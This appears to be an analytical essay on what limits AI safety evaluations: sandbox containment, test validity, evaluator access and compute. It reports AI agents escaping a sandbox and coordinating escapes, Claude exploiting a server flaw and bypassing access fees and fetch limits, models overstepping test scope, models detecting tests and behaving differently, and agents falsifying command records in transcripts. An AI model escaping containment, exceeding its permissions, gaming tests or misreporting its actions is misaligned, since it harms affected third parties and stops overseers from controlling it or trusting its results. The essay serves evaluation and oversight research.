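Running more agents increases the need for isolation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each agent has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out of the sandbox. With 100 agents, there is about a 10% chance that at least one will escape. With 10,000 agents, it is almost certain. To keep the overall chance at 1%, the sandbox must reduce each agent's chance to about 1 in 10,000 for 100 agents, or 1 in a million for 10,000 agents.

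In this simple model, the required reliability of the sandbox grows in proportion to the number of runs. That resembles a fixed proportion between containment and evaluation compute, but training compute matters only if better models are better at escaping. The resources used for containment also needn't grow in proportion to the number of runs. For example, a package server that isolated its users from one another would have closed this route regardless of the number of agents.

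The real agents weren't independent, which made matters worse. Once one agent had started the board, the others only had to find it, and more than 50 did within a few hours. An agent that joined later, with the same task as the founder but a larger budget, became a central organiser. During its active periods, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. One case can't show that the larger budget caused this, but evaluators who raise budgets to see a model's full ability should expect it to get better at escaping too.

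The incident also damaged the measurements that OpenAI was using this compute to obtain. Impossible tasks make a model look less able than it is. OpenAI hadn't implemented the check that the agents expected, so an agent could have passed by submitting a flag it had worked out from the benchmark's code. Agents that share solutions also don't provide independent samples. More runs under the same conditions would have repeated these faults.

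### Turning off the live internet

Three months later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of misbehaviour by Claude on real websites and systems. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form that it shouldn't have. It also worked around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal.

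Anthropic suspended live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). The suspension covers all internal evaluations and lasts until Anthropic has confirmed its security and monitoring measures, according to a Korean summary of the report on the forum PyTorchKR (2026). The cases in the summary came from ordinary work such as searching the web, filling in forms and collecting data.

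A closed test is safer but less realistic. On the live web, a model encounters logins, fees, broken pages and forms that real people will act on. Evaluators can build copies of these, but the copies include only what the evaluators thought of, and small oddities may reveal that the copies are fake. Neither Anthropic nor the UK's AISI seems to have measured how much misbehaviour closed tests miss.

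AISI's experience shows that a realistic test can reveal a serious problem in a few dozen runs. It used to give models internet access deliberately in its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of one such test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. AISI no longer enables internet access as standard. It later tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, and Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated.

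A model can also mistake a real target for a simulated one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests built by an outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error broke containment by connecting Claude to the open internet. Because Claude had been told that the targets were simulated, the tests were also a poor measure of its intentions.

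Clearer instructions would help with containment. PyTorchKR reports that Anthropic thinks some of the October failures might not have happened if the tasks had specified the target, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. But Anthropic also points out that real users give vague instructions every day. Unusually precise tasks therefore make a test safer but less like ordinary use.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's evidence

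Anthropic concluded in its August Risk Report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk.

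It makes sense to give more weight to the argument from limited capability, because a model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan poses little risk even if its aims are bad and nobody is watching it. The other arguments require evidence about the model's aims, which are harder to test, or about monitoring, which might have gaps. But the argument from limited capability may fail for a more capable model.

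The review points to several missing inputs, one of which was information. A few examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report led METR, without any new test runs, to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The examples also suggest that Anthropic needed better monitoring.

Access was also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on the internal version of the Risk Report and describe the work as relatively lightweight. They agreed to do it before Anthropic announced broader access for independent evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

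The lack of a reliable method is probably the hardest constraint to fix. Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled ways to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

None of these complaints is about compute, but the review was unlikely to reveal a shortage of it, because reviewers reading a report notice weak arguments and missing facts more easily than tests that nobody had enough compute to run.

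For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of the Risk Report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A reader of the public report could not easily have reached such a specific disagreement.

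According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so METR could not settle what it meant despite having access. Other researchers can't try because they can't see it.

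### Tests that models recognise

An evaluation can also be invalid, meaning its result doesn't reflect what the evaluator wants to know. Apollo Research's tests of Astra had this problem, because the model often showed awareness of being tested. Anthropic's August Risk Report lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. According to the news aggregator PulseAugur, METR had already said in a March 2026 review of Claude Opus 4.6 that this awareness might weaken Anthropic's alignment assessments.

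More runs reduce random error but leave bias, the consistent difference between what a test measures and the truth. If s is the spread of individual results and n is the number of independent runs, then

typical error = √(bias² + s²/n)

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it detects a test and misbehaves 2% of the time otherwise. If it detects half of the test runs, the average result is 1%, a bias of one percentage point. The typical error is about 1.4 points with 100 runs, 1.0 with 10,000, and still 1.0 with a million.

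More runs can make the result more misleading. One failure in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, which includes the correct figure of 2%. A hundred failures in 10,000 runs suggest a rate between 0.8% and 1.2%, so the larger test seems to rule out 2%.

Evaluators could remove this bias by discarding the runs in which a model mentions that it is being tested, but only if the model mentions it whenever it recognises the test. If it does so in half of the runs where it recognises the test, the remaining runs still average 1.3%. The bias can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, as it may have in AISI's test of Astra.

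According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR used AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning. The review helped establish that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming, and it also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist also made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. The AI review used compute, but the checklist mainly required OpenAI to share what it knew.

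### Tests that models outgrow

Some tests are valid for weaker models but can't show whether a stronger one is dangerous. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution because it had not yet determined whether the model had definitely passed the relevant capability threshold. Anthropic acknowledged in its policy revision that by early 2026 its models were passing most of the biology tests it could run quickly.

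Before the release of Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't find an upper limit to the model's capabilities. METR said it would need more hard tasks, ready to run, to establish a limit through testing alone. Extra attempts at the existing tasks wouldn't have helped, as with AISI's longest hacking tasks.

METR still concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this on the trend from earlier models, a small amount of extra information from Anthropic, and mistakes it saw the model make. For example, the model sometimes misread detailed instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. An evaluator can therefore learn something from how a model approaches a task even when its score no longer helps.

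In a June progress report, METR (2026) lists other evidence of this kind. METR used eight open-ended challenge tasks, ranging from hacking its own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. It also considered how AI performs in the real world, and whether things people would expect to see from more capable models are missing. Such evidence can help when benchmarks no longer suffice, but it depends more on judgement.

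### Does the weakest input set the limit?

These cases seem to fit a Leontief function with a different list of inputs:

q = min(validity, containment, access, evaluation compute)

Each input here is measured relative to how much of it the evaluation needs. OpenAI had enough compute but not enough containment, METR's October reviewers lacked access, and Apollo's tests of Astra lacked validity. In each case, adding more of an input that was already sufficient would have helped little. Training compute is not one of these inputs, although training a more capable model may increase the need for all of them.

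However, failures selected for attention can't establish this function. Investigators look for what went wrong and naturally find a missing input. Evaluations in which extra compute made up for a weakness elsewhere rarely become news. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Such records would be more useful for this question if they also covered near misses and similar evaluations that went well.

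Under the error formula, compute and validity can also partly replace each other, up to a limit, much as repeated attempts and new questions can. A minimum function would not allow this. Suppose an evaluator wants a typical error of half a percentage point for behaviour that occurs in about 1% of runs. This takes about 1,100 runs if the bias is 0.4 points, but only about 620 if the bias is 0.3 points. If the bias is half a point or more, no number of runs is enough. The elasticity is again 0.5 if we measure validity as 1/bias².

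Containment departs from the Leontief function in the other direction. In that function, extra compute without enough containment is merely wasted, but at OpenAI it gave more agents a chance to join an attack. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety since the recent incidents. A company might do this because it can't improve containment as fast as it can add compute, or because more training would increase the risk, so we can't infer from the slowdown which function is right.

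### What compute can buy

A defender of compute budgets could reply that developers can get many of the missing inputs with money and chips. AI models can simulate realistic websites, monitor other models and read more transcripts than people can. Anthropic's search for cybersecurity incidents supports this. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which Claude also had internet access. After finding a fourth incident in that set, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of access and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. A person spending five minutes on each flagged transcript would have needed about 770,000 hours to read them all.

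Compute can also improve containment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also ran automated monitors over recent evaluations and found several sandbox configuration errors that models had used, although none led to outside systems being compromised. Such monitors use more compute as the number of runs grows, so developers could plausibly budget for them as a share of evaluation compute.

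But compute was useful in these cases only because people also requested and provided information. Anthropic discovered the transcripts missing from its first scan while assembling material to share with METR, so the outside request helped reveal the gap. In the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 in free credits, around ten times the cost of the original HAL study. They also needed three visits to OpenAI. During one visit, the company gave them a more complete set of transcripts, which more credits wouldn't have produced.

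Reading transcripts also has limits. Wijk and colleagues had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents that they describe as "often-unreliable", because the transcripts were too long and numerous for people to read in full. The agents under investigation had also learned to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another, and more than 7% of the transcripts contained such false entries. These were small, obvious experiments, and the investigators saw no agent succeed in changing the original records. If one did, reading more of the altered transcripts wouldn't reveal what had happened.
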